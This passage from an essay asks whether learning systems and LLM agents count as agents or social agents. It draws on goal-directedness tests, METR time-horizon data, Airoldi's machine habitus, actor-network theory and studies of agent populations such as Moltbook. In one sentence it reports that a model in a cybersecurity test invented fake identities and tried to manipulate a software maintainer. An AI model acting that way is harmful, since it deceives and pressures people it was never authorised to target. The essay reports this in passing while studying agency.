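Kenton and colleagues have two objections to the rival test. If a system has only a few possible behaviours, such as a single choice between left and right, citing a goal cannot make the description shorter. And because the test is based only on a system's actual behaviour, it may count the rock in the pipe as an agent that wants to stop the water. The ranker differs from the rock because its success is no accident. Training shaped it to predict comments, and people decided to rank by those predictions. On this view, an observer of the frozen ranker detects the result of goal-directed work that happened elsewhere. Kenton and colleagues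 note that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

### Four features that come in degrees

Chan and colleagues do not draw a line between tools and agents. They list four features and regard a system as more agentic the more of them it has, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: the system can reach a goal without instructions about how to do so.
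- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world without a human stepping in between.
- Goal-directedness: it behaves as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

They illustrate this with a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to think of the queries, choose the papers, read them and write the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic. The user no longer has to say which papers are relevant, but she may also lose the chance to.

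The idea comes partly from the economic theory of delegation, in which a principal gives a task to an agent whose incentives and information differ from her own. The price-setting program fits this well, because the shop asks for profit without specifying the prices, and the prices take effect without anyone approving them. The thermostat also acts directly and behaves as if it had an objective, but its designer specified exactly how it pursues that objective. The LLM agent ranks highest of the five, but its impact becomes less direct if its user insists on approving every purchase, even though the model is the same. How agentic a system is in this sense therefore depends partly on the deployer.

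### Four meanings of autonomy

Chan and colleagues avoid the word "autonomy" because it combines several things that they want to keep apart. In the dispute about learning systems, it has at least four meanings:

- Unattended operation: the system runs for a long time without a human operator. This is the roboticist George Bekey's definition.
- Learned behaviour: what the system does comes from its own experience. Russell and Norvig's textbook holds that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge.
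- Unpredictability: the designer and deployer cannot tell in advance what the system will do.
- Self-chosen ends: the system decides what to pursue. This is closest to the origin of the word, which Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, traces to the self-government of Greek city-states.

| System | Unattended operation | Learned behaviour | Unpredictability | Self-chosen ends |
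|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No |
| Spam filter | Yes, though users correct it | Yes | For unusual messages | No |
| Feed ranker | Yes for each feed, though staff adjust the weights | Yes | Yes, for individual posts | No |
| Price-setting program | Yes | Yes | Yes, especially against similar programs | No |
| LLM agent | For the length of a task | Yes, mostly from training before use | Yes | Intermediate goals only |

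A thermostat can run unattended for years, so unattended operation is not new. The other four systems differ from it because they learn their behaviour, which is enough to give them "some independence" from their designers. But none of the five chooses its final ends. An argument from one kind of autonomy to another is therefore likely to fail.

### How long a task models can complete

The best-known measurements of unattended work come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put the horizon of leading models at around 50 minutes on mostly software tasks, and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR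 (2026) estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), these evaluations added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and showed some capabilities still improving exponentially.

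METR explains that these horizons measure how much human labour a model can replace, not how long it can work alone, and that models usually finish much faster than people. Tasks below the horizon are not always safe to hand over, because some jobs are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were also 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

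The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

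Ordinary work may also be harder than the tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Models also did worse where success depended on judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

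These are all reasons to be careful when estimating how much work a model can do unattended, but the growth is still large. It is not evidence either way on whether models choose their own goals, because METR sets every task and decides what counts as success. A model could reach a time horizon of a year and still pursue only the goals people gave it.

### Unpredictability and dice

Being unpredictable does not make a learning system autonomous, though people often call one autonomous because it surprises its designers. They argue that if the staff who built a feed ranker cannot predict which post it will put first, then the staff do not control it and its behaviour must be its own. By this reasoning, dice would be autonomous too, because nobody can predict how they will land.

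The formal tests support this objection. When Orseau and colleagues moved their triangle at random for 100 steps, the test gave a 92% probability that it was a device. But the device and agent descriptions both predicted its moves slightly worse than assuming that all four directions were equally likely at every step.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score for how much better one can predict a system by supposing that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. A mouse that can go left or right scores 0.69 if it always goes towards the cheese, 0.19 if it does so 80% of the time, and zero if it moves at random. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is equally far from random.

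A feed ranker is unpredictable in a different way from dice, because an observer who cannot tell which post will come first tomorrow can still be confident that it will be one likely to attract comments. Similarly, a beginner playing a chess master cannot predict the master's moves but can predict that the master will win. Being able to predict the result but not the steps is good evidence that a system is working towards a goal, though it does not show that the system chose the goal.

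Unpredictability also depends on who is predicting. A frozen ranker with no random element always gives the same output for the same input, and a person with its internal numbers and enough time could calculate that output. Its designers are surprised because the calculation is long and involves data they have not seen. Where a chatbot's answers do vary at random, Rehak points out that developers chose to build in the randomness. The price-setting program is harder to predict, even for someone who has its code, because what it learns depends on how its rivals respond.

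Being unable to predict a system is also different from being unable to control it. X's staff could not have known what millions of feeds would contain and had very little control over any single feed, but they could shift all of them by changing one weight. Surprise may not excuse the makers, since they may have known that the system would surprise them.

### Goals from outside

Rehak argues that AI systems are tools and have no agency in any meaningful sense. He holds that agency implies an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, an alternative course of action, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. AI systems get their goals from outside. Manufacturers and operators modify systems that fail to serve their purpose, which he takes as further evidence that the systems are tools. He also says that engineers originally called a machine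 "autonomous" only because it had more flexibility than a conveyor belt in how it achieved its goals, and he would prefer to call driving "automated" rather than "autonomous".

He is right that people set the final goals of such systems, but his claim that people also have to determine the rules is not true of learned behaviour, in the ordinary sense of "rule". People gave the spam filter a goal and a way of learning, but it learned how to sort email from the data.

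Staff's ability to modify the ranker is weaker evidence against its agency than it seems, because managers correct their employees too. The relevant question is who notices a change. The ranker can adjust to shifts in readers' habits through retraining, without anyone stepping in, but staff have to change the weights when the firm's interests shift. Their intervention is good evidence that the firm is an agent, but it does not settle whether the ranker is one with respect to its own, narrower objective.

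Rehak also denies that current systems have any internal representation of the situation. The claim is hard to accept even for the feed ranker, which stores an estimate of how likely a reader is to comment on a post. The estimate may fall well short of a belief, but it represents something about the reader and affects what she sees. The claim is even harder to accept for an LLM agent that has to keep track of which hotel it has booked.

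*Discovering Agents* allows a system to be an agent even if its goals come from outside, since it counts a thermostat as an agent only when the people who gave it its purpose are included. An external goal can also leave the system to decide much of how to pursue it. In the cybersecurity test of Mythos 5, people set the goal, but nobody told the model to invent fake identities. The final goal's origin made little difference to the maintainer whom the model tried to manipulate.

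Rehak's main concern is that talk of machine agency diverts attention from the organisations that build, buy and deploy these systems. But he includes responsibility in his definition of agency, so granting a machine agency seems to take some responsibility away from those organisations. Chan and colleagues, who separate agency from responsibility, agree that such talk can hide human decisions and the often exploited labour behind AI systems. They argue, however, that people who assume machines cannot have agency will fail to recognise when they are giving up their own. This warning already applies to machines without ends of their own, such as a feed ranker that chooses what people read, unattended and by a method that no one wrote down.

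## What it means to call an algorithm a social agent

Sociologists who call algorithms social agents focus more on how a system interacts with people other than its makers, whereas most tests for agency examine the system alone or together with its makers. These sociologists also usually require less of an agent than philosophers do. Anthony Giddens, whom Airoldi cites, equates agency with the capability to "make a difference" to a course of events, although he was writing about human individuals. Because many things make a difference, calling an agent "social" has to imply something more. For Airoldi, it means that a learning system gets its behaviour from a culture and then acts on that culture.

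### Machine habitus

Airoldi took the central idea of *Machine Habitus* (2021) from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. A person's *habitus* is the set of lasting dispositions that she acquires from her surroundings, such as how she speaks to a doctor or which music she thinks is meant for people like her. *Loops, ladders and links* (Fourcade and Johns, 2020) explains that she picks up some of these dispositions early and without noticing, as children do in a family, and others through methodical teaching. In surroundings like those that formed her, she is what Bourdieu called a "fish in water" and takes the world around her for granted.

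When people act on their dispositions, they in turn maintain or change the conditions that the next generation learns from. Cavalcante Silva, who reviewed Airoldi's book, thinks Bourdieu's theory appeals to Airoldi mainly because it describes agents whose actions are neither dictated by outside forces nor entirely their own. Learning systems fit this description fairly well. A spam filter, for example, follows rules that nobody wrote down, but its standard for what counts as junk came from outside the filter.

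*Machine habitus* is Airoldi's term for the cultural dispositions that a system acquires by learning from data. He does not think that the system is conscious or understands anything. Rödl, another reviewer, describes the three stages by which a system trained on existing examples acquires its habitus:

1. People set the system up for a purpose. Airoldi calls their influence the *deus in machina* (the god in the machine), and it corresponds roughly to a child's genes.
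2. The system trains on data from a wide population, which corresponds to early childhood.
3. Once in use, it adapts to particular people, much as an adult adapts to a new workplace.

### One recommender in the loop

Suppose a streaming company builds a program to recommend songs. Its staff train the program to predict whether a listener will play a song to the end, which they use as a proxy for enjoyment. This choice already favours some songs over others, because people finish songs they have forgotten are playing.

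The program then trains on the listening histories of millions of people, which record who played what but nothing about melody or lyrics. From these it may learn that people who play a certain folk singer seldom play dance music. This pattern has social causes, including what music the listeners' parents owned, what the radio played and what their friends would have laughed at. The data contains only the results of these causes, but the program can still use it to reproduce the division between the two audiences without having a label for either.

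Now a new listener plays the folk singer, and the program has to choose between recommending two other musicians, B and C. Of the singer's 1,000 existing listeners, 300 also play B and 250 also play C. B may have this small lead only because a radio producer liked him. The program recommends B to the 700 who do not yet play him, and a fifth of them, 140 people, start listening to him. Nobody recommends C, and only 2% of the 750 who do not play her, 15 people, find her on their own. B now has 440 of the singer's listeners and C has 265. His lead has grown from 50 to 175, and when the company retrains the program, the data will correctly show that people who like the folk singer clearly prefer B. If other musicians notice, some may start to sound like B.

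Airoldi writes that there is "nothing personal" in automated music recommendation, because taste is a product of conditions people share. The program could choose for the new listener only because she resembled others. Such recommendations also reach many people. Airoldi cites a 2015 estimate that they produced about 80% of the hours streamed on Netflix.

However, the growth of B's lead is not enough to make the program an agent. A printed chart of best-selling records also sends listeners to whatever is already ahead, and nobody calls a chart a social agent. Unlike the chart, the recommender can send B to one listener and a string quartet to the next, using connections between audiences that it learned and that perhaps no one at the company has noticed. Airoldi's theory is about these learned connections. It traces them to a social origin, which the phrase "the algorithm decided" does not,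 and it explains why the same program would recommend differently after training in another country.

Airoldi distinguishes four cases, depending on how much the program and the listener know about each other and whether their tastes agree. A program that has a lot of information about a listener who knows little about it can *assist* her, by playing what she would have chosen anyway, or *nudge* her towards something else. When she understands the program, or when it has little information about her, the two may *collaborate*, as when she skips songs on purpose to teach it. They may also *misunderstand* each other, as when her nephew borrows her phone and she gets nursery rhymes for a week. Airoldi would like designers to replace opaque systems that seem to know everything with more "ignorant" ones that learn through exchange with their users.

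Airoldi applies a similar scheme to what he calls symbolic boundaries, the lines along which people rank and group things, such as serious and commercial music. A recommender can confirm one person's tastes or lead her away from them. Across a whole platform, it can reinforce divisions that most people already accept, or redraw them. In Rödl's summary, redrawing them matters most for who holds power in a field, and it happens, for instance, when the goals or assumptions behind the system change. The company usually makes such changes, so even in Airoldi's scheme the effects that matter most for power often start with people.

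Cavalcante Silva's main reservation concerns Bourdieu, whose critics complain that habitus seems to be fixed early in life and to leave people little room to change. The concept may fit machines badly for the opposite reason, because a streaming company can replace its model overnight, and the new model will have none of the old one's dispositions unless they are also in the new data.

### Agency in the arrangement

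Many sociologists would object that the recommender is the wrong thing to look at. They draw on *actor-network theory*, which Bruno Latour and others developed in the 1980s. In this theory, an *actant* is anything, human or not, that affects what happens. Fourcade and Johns's examples include a seat belt, a mathematical formula, microbes and scallops. The theory treats society as something that people and things hold together.

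Latour's best-known example comes from *Technology is Society Made Durable* (1991). A hotel manager wants guests to leave their room keys at the desk when they go out. Guests forget because, in Keymolen's retelling, they care more about seeing Paris than about returning keys. So the manager attaches a metal weight to each key. The weight has no intentions, but it makes guests more likely to do what the manager wants. It has this effect only in an arrangement that includes a desk, a manager who wants the keys and guests who dislike carrying heavy keys.

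In *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (1992), Latour proposes working out what a thing does by imagining what people would have to do without it. Without an automatic door-closer, for example, a building needs a porter or many well-trained visitors. He calls the transfer of such work to a thing *delegation*, and the behaviour the thing then imposes on people *prescription*. One hydraulic closer he describes takes its energy from whoever pushes the door, so his grandmother and small nephews cannot get in by themselves. Presumably no one designed it to keep them out, so even a device that learns nothing can have unintended social effects.

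Applied to algorithms, this leads to what Airoldi calls the networked view. *Algorithms as culture*, by the anthropologist Nick Seaver, describes algorithms as "heterogeneous and diffuse sociotechnical systems" rather than fixed formulas. In a passage that Airoldi quotes, Seaver calls them large networked systems "with hundreds of hands reaching into them" to adjust settings and swap parts, rather than little boxes standing on their own. Spotify's Discover Weekly, for example, is a playlist that an algorithm assembles for each user. On the networked view, the algorithm's agency cannot be separated from that of the people who maintain it, the data they collect and the goals they set, even though the playlist looks like the work of a single program. The sociologist Michel Callon made the same point about aeroplanes, in a line quoted in *Politicizing algorithms by other means* (Jaton and Vinck,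 2022), saying that Air France makes an aircraft fly rather than the aircraft flying by itself.

The sociologist Malte Ziewitz thinks writers who ignore all this have created an "algorithmic drama". Jaton and Vinck explain that it has two acts. In the first, algorithms appear as powerful forces that somebody ought to regulate. In the second, they turn out to be inscrutable, sometimes even to their makers. But a force nobody can understand seems even more powerful, so the first act begins again. Barocas, Hood and Ziewitz (2013) had raised the problem earlier in *Governing Algorithms*, where they called algorithms "somewhat of a modern myth" and asked what exactly algorithms do.

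The criticism is fair against anyone who treats a system's opacity as evidence of its power, since even a broken lift is opaque to most passengers. But the program may still contribute something of its own, and that contribution can be measured even though the parts depend on one another. It takes the whole of Air France to fly an aircraft, but investigators can trace a crash to one faulty sensor. Similarly, the streaming company could keep its staff, songs and listeners, replace only the recommender, say with a random playlist, and see what happens to B's lead.

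Airoldi regards the two views as complementary, but he thinks the comparison with a hotel key is limited. A recommender changes its predictions when listeners change their behaviour, whereas the weight on the key is the same for every guest all year.

### Algorithms that deal with one another

The networked view works best where people keep intervening in a system. They intervene much less during automated trading, where programs send orders to an exchange within a fraction of a second and other programs respond before anyone could have read the first order. According to Limn's *Cool Trading*, people still develop, test and monitor the algorithms, and take the profits and losses, but machines increasingly do the trading. The Conversation's *Financial trading bots have fascinating similarities to people* adds that these programs form expectations about one another's expectations.

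The sociologist Christian Borch concludes that actor-network theory is poorly suited to such markets. In a passage that Airoldi quotes, he writes that the theory "fails to account" for what is distinctive about activity between algorithms, because it focuses on how human agency is bound up with things. He also holds that learning systems in some domains have "true independent agency" and are not just delegates like Latour's door-closer.

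Suppose one program sells a share because its price has dipped, and the sale pushes the price down fast enough to trigger a second program, whose selling triggers a third. Each program follows a sensible rule for limiting losses, but together they can cause a crash. *Crowd behaviour in financial markets* (Borch, 2020) describes the 2010 crash, when US markets lost trillions of dollars in value in little more than 36 minutes, as crowd behaviour among algorithms that were each programmed to behave rationally. Tracing every program back to its firm would reveal many reasonable decisions but would not explain the crash.

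This shows that the interaction matters, but not that the programs are agents. *Cool Trading* describes financial algorithms that typically react to preset conditions, and simple devices can also produce results that nobody planned. If a heater's thermostat is set to 22 degrees and an air conditioner in the same room is set to 20, they will work against each other all day and run up the tenant's energy bill, even though neither device has learned anything.

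Borch's more recent work comes closer to supporting his claim. The University of Copenhagen's *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026), a notice of his book of the same name, reports that he studied financial markets for more than a decade and conducted over 200 interviews. Trading firms used to write their strategies by hand or in code. Now they build models that generate the strategies, and some of these are opaque even to their designers. Here no person wrote the strategy itself, let alone its interactions with other strategies.

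Supporters of Latour can reasonably answer that nothing in actor-network theory forbids the study of things that deal mainly with other things, since hinges, springs and pistons already act on one another in his account of the door. Borch's complaint is better understood as a criticism of what the theory's followers tend to study. It also applies to the kettle shop's price-setting program, since much of what that program learns comes from rival software, and even more strongly to groups of LLM agents.

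### Communication without understanding

The sociologist Elena Esposito (2017), in *Artificial Communication*, begins with the unqualified claim that algorithms are "social agents". She means that people use them both as tools and as partners in communication. She is interested in the information users get from a machine and the effects of that information, rather than how the machine works internally.

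Esposito uses Niklas Luhmann's theory of communication because the ordinary view, that two people communicate when they come to share a thought, seems to rule out a partner that has none. Luhmann starts with the receiver. In his theory, communication takes place when someone understands, rightly or wrongly, that somebody else meant to convey something. If a man waves away a fly and a woman across the street thinks he is saying goodbye, communication has occurred, and it may affect how they greet each other the next day. Since this doesn't depend on what the man was actually thinking, the theory does not exclude a sender with no thoughts from the start.

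A thing can provide information without being a partner in communication. People learn the time from a watch, but they do not get angry with it for being late or wonder what it intends. If a watch becomes unpredictable, its owner concludes that it is broken rather than original. Communication also requires what sociologists since Talcott Parsons have called *double contingency*, meaning that both sides could act otherwise, each chooses in light of what the other may do, and both know this.

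An algorithm cannot meet that condition literally, so Esposito looks for a substitute. A child who plays with a robotic toy supplies both sides of the exchange, because she reads her own meanings into the toy's reactions, much as a person can see herself from a new angle in a mirror without meeting anybody else. A learning algorithm connected to the web goes further because it reworks what other users have done. When the recommender offers B to the new listener, she encounters something that comes from strangers rather than from her own taste or the machine's. But none of those strangers recommended B to her, and none of them may ever have thought that people like her would enjoy him.

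Esposito, who wrote before today's chatbots existed, thought that algorithms succeeded partly because their makers had stopped trying to reproduce human understanding. Whether current models understand anything is disputed, but her account doesn't depend on the answer. It is incomplete for chatbots, however, because their users encounter the developer's preferences as well as a reworking of what other people wrote.

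It also follows from her account that whether an algorithm is a partner depends on the user. One person may use a chatbot to find web pages, while another asks the same chatbot whether to leave her husband and weighs its reply as she would a friend's. Esposito leaves open whether to broaden the concept of communication to include such cases or to use a new concept for them.

### Technologies like print and markets

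One can accept that learning systems change a culture and still deny that they are agents. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that large AI models are cultural and social technologies, comparable to print or markets. They think this description may explain more than treating the models primarily as humanlike subjects, as Bülbül (2026) reports in *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents*. A library lets readers use what strangers have learned, and a market price reflects what thousands of buyers and sellers know, even if they never meet. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for advice is drawing on what other people have written, not consulting a party with views of its own.

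Markets are a particularly good comparison because they have large effects that no one intends. When flour becomes expensive, each baker raises the price of bread to cover costs, and poorer families eat less of it. We may say that the market hurt them, but few people would attribute intentions to the market.

In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) argue that learning algorithms sort people into categories as a bureaucracy does and allocate things in a self-adjusting way as a market does. Netflix, for example, assigns each viewer to one of more than two thousand "microcommunities", and her choices can change which one she is in. People who know that an office has classified them can conform or complain, and officials may then change the category. Neither response is possible for people who don't know that a platform has classified them, although the program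 keeps adjusting to their behaviour. Farrell and Fourcade add that these systems still have a hierarchy behind them, because the platforms' business priorities determine what the algorithms maximise, but it has become harder to see.

The comparison with bureaucracy supports critics of machine agency less than it appears to. List counts suitably organised firms, courts and states as agents, and all of these use bureaucracy to classify people. So something can be both a social technology and an agent. The comparison with print avoids this problem but fits LLM agents poorly, because an LLM agent can find that a hotel is full, choose another and pay the deposit, which a printed travel guide cannot do. The technology view seems to leave out very little about a chatbot that only answers questions. Once the same model can send email and spend money, the view still explains where its abilities come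 from but explains less about what it will do with them.

### Social actors and traffic lights

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, also compare language models with writing, print and the search engine, yet they conclude that the models are "a new kind of social actor". They credit Parsons with the criterion that a social actor is any entity whose behaviour influences the behaviour of others within a social system. Widely used language models meet this criterion because people base decisions on their answers. A person may describe a symptom and, depending on the reply, see a doctor or wait. Many such decisions add up to collective outcomes, which shape the data on which developers train later models. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno state that none of this implies consciousness or moral agency.

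They define *delegation* as adopting a model's recommendation or framing in a decision that matters, with little checking or independent thought. They concede that nobody knows how common this is, because most studies measure willingness or self-reported use. But their criterion requires only influence, which is easier to show. They cite research that found vocabulary typical of language models in academic writing and even in podcasts.

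A traffic light also meets the criterion. When it changes colour, drivers stop, which produces a collective pattern that no single driver chose. Latour would accept this, since he uses a traffic light as an example of a thing that prescribes behaviour to people, who may disobey it. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to say that language models are something new, because the criterion does not distinguish them from traffic lights.

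Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno could appeal to their fuller, later description. They write that researchers study social actors as entities with characteristic patterns of behaviour, with interests or something that functions like interests, and with the capacity to reproduce or disrupt norms. A traffic light has nothing that functions like an interest, so it would not qualify. But appealing to interests brings back the dispute about goals that the simple criterion seemed to avoid.

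Another solution is to require feedback, so that the entity also has to change in response to the people it influences. This excludes a light on a fixed timer but not one that lengthens the green phase when a sensor detects a queue, and a city could easily train such a light on traffic data. Double contingency, which also goes back to Parsons, is a stricter requirement. A traffic light does not meet it, because drivers do not wonder what the light expects of them. The table applies these ideas to the traffic light and the five test systems.

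| System | Actant | Has a machine habitus | Partner in communication | Influences others' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | Yes | No, on a fixed timer | No | Yes |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | Barely: a cold tenant puts on a jumper |
| Spam filter | Yes | Yes: it learns what its users regard as junk | Hardly: few users take its sorting as a message | Yes: people don't answer mail they never see |
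| Feed ranker | Yes | Yes | Partly: its order reflects other users' choices | Yes |
| Price-setting program | Yes | Slight: it learns how buyers and rivals react to prices | Doubtful | Yes |
| LLM agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, for users who treat it as one | Yes |

The first and last columns hardly distinguish between the systems, so being an actant or influencing people cannot be what makes a learning system special. Machine habitus applies only to systems that learn from people, though these include the spam filter. Only Esposito's idea distinguishes the LLM agent from the other systems, and only for some users.

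A loose criterion can still help researchers decide what to study. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno propose giving several language models the same dilemmas to see whether models with similar training give similar advice. If they do, millions of people who think they are getting independent opinions may be getting nearly the same one, which would be worth knowing whether or not language models count as actors.

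### Anthropomorphism and accountability

Words like "socialisation" and "habitus" come from the study of human beings, and Airoldi admits that his approach can degenerate into a "soft anthropomorphism". The risk is that readers will make assumptions about a recommender that are subtler than thinking it has feelings. A child who grows up among folk musicians acquires loyalties as well as habits, and may be ashamed to be caught listening to something else, whereas a recommender learns which songs go together and has no stake in any of them.

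Latour, by contrast, defends anthropomorphism. His example is a door-closer that broke down one winter, after which someone put up a notice saying it was "on strike". To sociologists who find such language unscientific, he replies that the device already has a human shape in three respects: people made it, it does a person's job, and it shapes how people behave. All three are true of the recommender. They are reasons to examine its connections with people, but one can do that without attributing human motives to it.

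The more practical worry is accountability. Airoldi concedes that emphasizing autonomy can help managers disclaim control, which is one reason he values the networked view. Its followers spend long periods among the people who build and run these systems. They have drawn attention to workers who go unnoticed when machines are described as autonomous, such as those who label data, check a system's output or even impersonate the AI. Fourcade and Johns likewise find people everywhere "in the loop" on social media, many of them poorly paid.

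Yet the networked view can blur responsibility too. If agency belongs to an arrangement involving hundreds of people, each can blame the others. A manager who blames the whole system reveals as little about who was responsible as one who blames the algorithm. Airoldi's conclusion is more definite than the phrase "social agent" suggests. According to Rödl, he locates the power over people's digital lives ultimately in the culture behind the code, which includes the goals of platform owners and the habits and prejudices of those whose behaviour trains the machine. These two groups had quite different options. The listeners who gave B his early lead were only playing music, whereas the company's staff chose what the program would predict and could have chosen something else.

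## How AI agents behave among themselves

If learning systems are social agents, a population of them should develop social patterns that no one programmed. Borch thinks automated trading already shows such patterns. LLM agents are easier to study than trading programs because they interact in words.

Researchers who find a pattern in agents' behavior still have to explain it. Agents may behave alike because they influence one another, but they can also do so without interacting if they are copies of one model or follow the same instructions. People may also be steering them. An older dispute about Wikipedia shows how easily an observer can choose the wrong explanation.

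### Did Wikipedia's bots fight?

Wikipedia's volunteers use bots, simple programs that make routine edits. *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016) reported that these bots were undoing one another's edits in massive numbers, and concluded that Wikipedia had serious problems with how it regulated them. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018) examined the bots' edits more closely. If every removal of another account's addition counts as a conflict, the most aggressive conflict on record took place in March 2013, when a bot called Addbot removed links between Wikipedia's language versions. But Addbot was cleaning up links that were redundant because Wikipedia had just moved them to a central database.

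Both papers could report the same number of removals. Calling the removals a fight suggests that the bots had opposing aims, but people had decided to reorganise their encyclopedia and used a bot to do it.

### How a convention arises

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, looked for social patterns under much tighter control. They used the naming game, in which players try to choose the same name without discussing it. Each group had 24 agents, all running on the same model. The experimenters' program repeatedly picked two agents at random and gave each the same ten letters in a shuffled order. If both chose the same letter, each gained 100 points; otherwise, each lost 50. Each agent's prompt included the choices and scores from its last five games, but not the fact that it belonged to a group.

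At first, two agents choosing at random match about one time in ten. In a version with only two letters, agents that matched in their first game repeated their letter 99.4% of the time, and those that failed to match switched to their partner's letter 97.3% of the time. More agents therefore adopt a letter that has a small lead, and they spread it further. Groups of every model eventually agreed on a single letter, as did groups of 200 agents.

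Although the experimenters rewarded agreement within each pair, no one rewarded it across the group or chose the winning letter, so the convention came from the interaction. But a simple mathematical model whose players do little more than remember and repeat names produces nearly the same curve. Shared conventions are therefore poor evidence that a group's members are sophisticated, though they are good evidence of a group-level process.

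More surprisingly, groups preferred some letters even when single agents did not. When agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 had only Q and M to choose from and no games to remember, they chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. By the third game they chose it 56.3% of the time. The difference came from how the model treated mixed experiences. An agent that had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, chose M next in 84.8% of cases. When the experimenters swapped the letters in this history, the agent chose Q in only 45.1% of cases. As M became more common, agents met it more often in successful games, which pushed the group further towards it.

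Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers must test for bias in groups as well as in single agents. This seems right, but the group's bias starts with a lopsided response in the individual model, which a tester could find by giving one agent the right invented history. The test with ten letters is also harder to interpret than the one with two, because two of the four models already favoured some letters before playing.

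Once a group had settled on a letter, the experimenters added agents that always used the other one. In earlier experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to overturn a convention. Among the LLM agents, the threshold ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had adopted. Groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter even when the experimenters added no such agents.

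### Agents that think alike

Some group patterns arise without the agents influencing one another. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services, one able to complete six jobs and the other two. The researchers gave all nine agents the same number in some groups and gave each agent a different number in others. With two of the models, the agents chose each service about equally often in both conditions, but groups whose agents had different numbers completed more jobs. Agents with the same number tended to make the same choice at the same time, so they overloaded one service and left the other idle.

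*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) found something similar with traffic. People and agents received the same forecast about what other drivers would do. Of the 240 people, 129 averaged less than an hour per journey, but none of the agents did. The paper suggests that sharing a model gives many agents similar rules for anticipating others, even if their experiences differ.

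These traffic jams don't require social behavior, even though nobody designed them and no single agent caused them. They can form when agents independently do the same thing at the same time. Anyone who finds thousands of agents acting alike therefore needs to rule out a common cause before concluding that they have a culture.

### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, opened in January 2026. Every member is supposed to be an LLM agent. A person sets up an agent with a program called OpenClaw and installs Moltbook's instructions. The agent then visits the site on a schedule and works through a checklist fetched from Moltbook's server, which may involve reading the feed, commenting or posting. Within days, accounts were debating their own consciousness, announcing a religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk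 called it the very early stages of the singularity, the point at which AI progress escapes human control.

In the largest study, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook over eight months, and analyzed them with methods that other researchers had used on human communities. As on human platforms, a few posts attract enormous discussions while most get little attention. The rate of new comments is roughly inversely proportional to a post's age, so a ten-hour-old post gets them about a tenth as fast as a one-hour-old post. The clearest difference from human platforms is in voting. A post with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but only about six times as many on Moltbook.

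These results hold up well, partly because De Marzo and colleagues removed posts that spam bots had flooded, which were 0.8% of posts but carried about half of the comments collected. The results are less clear as evidence about the agents, because Moltbook copied Reddit's design, including a feed that can rank posts by votes. Any such feed gives more attention to whatever is already popular, as the song recommender did with B, so some of the resemblance to human communities may come from the site and not from its members. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) also found that the volume of interaction grew with the network much as it does among people, but that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of it.

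### Do the agents respond to one another?

A group of agents can have human-like statistics without its members responding to each other. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether agents on Moltbook learn from approval. They divided each agent's posts into batches, such as ten at a time, and identified the best- and worst-scoring posts in each. If agents learned from votes, their next batch should be closer in meaning to the successful posts and further from the unsuccessful ones. The researchers found neither change, and the results were almost the same when they shuffled the scores at random. Commenting on a post also didn't make an agent's later posts more similar to it.

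The voting test is weaker than it looks because more than half of all posts on Moltbook received no upvotes, so the agents often had little to learn from. The result for comments doesn't have this problem. It contrasts sharply with the naming game, in which agents almost always copied a partner after failing to match. One likely reason is that the naming-game prompt included each agent's past results, while Moltbook's checklist did not include checking for replies to the agent's own posts until around the start of March.

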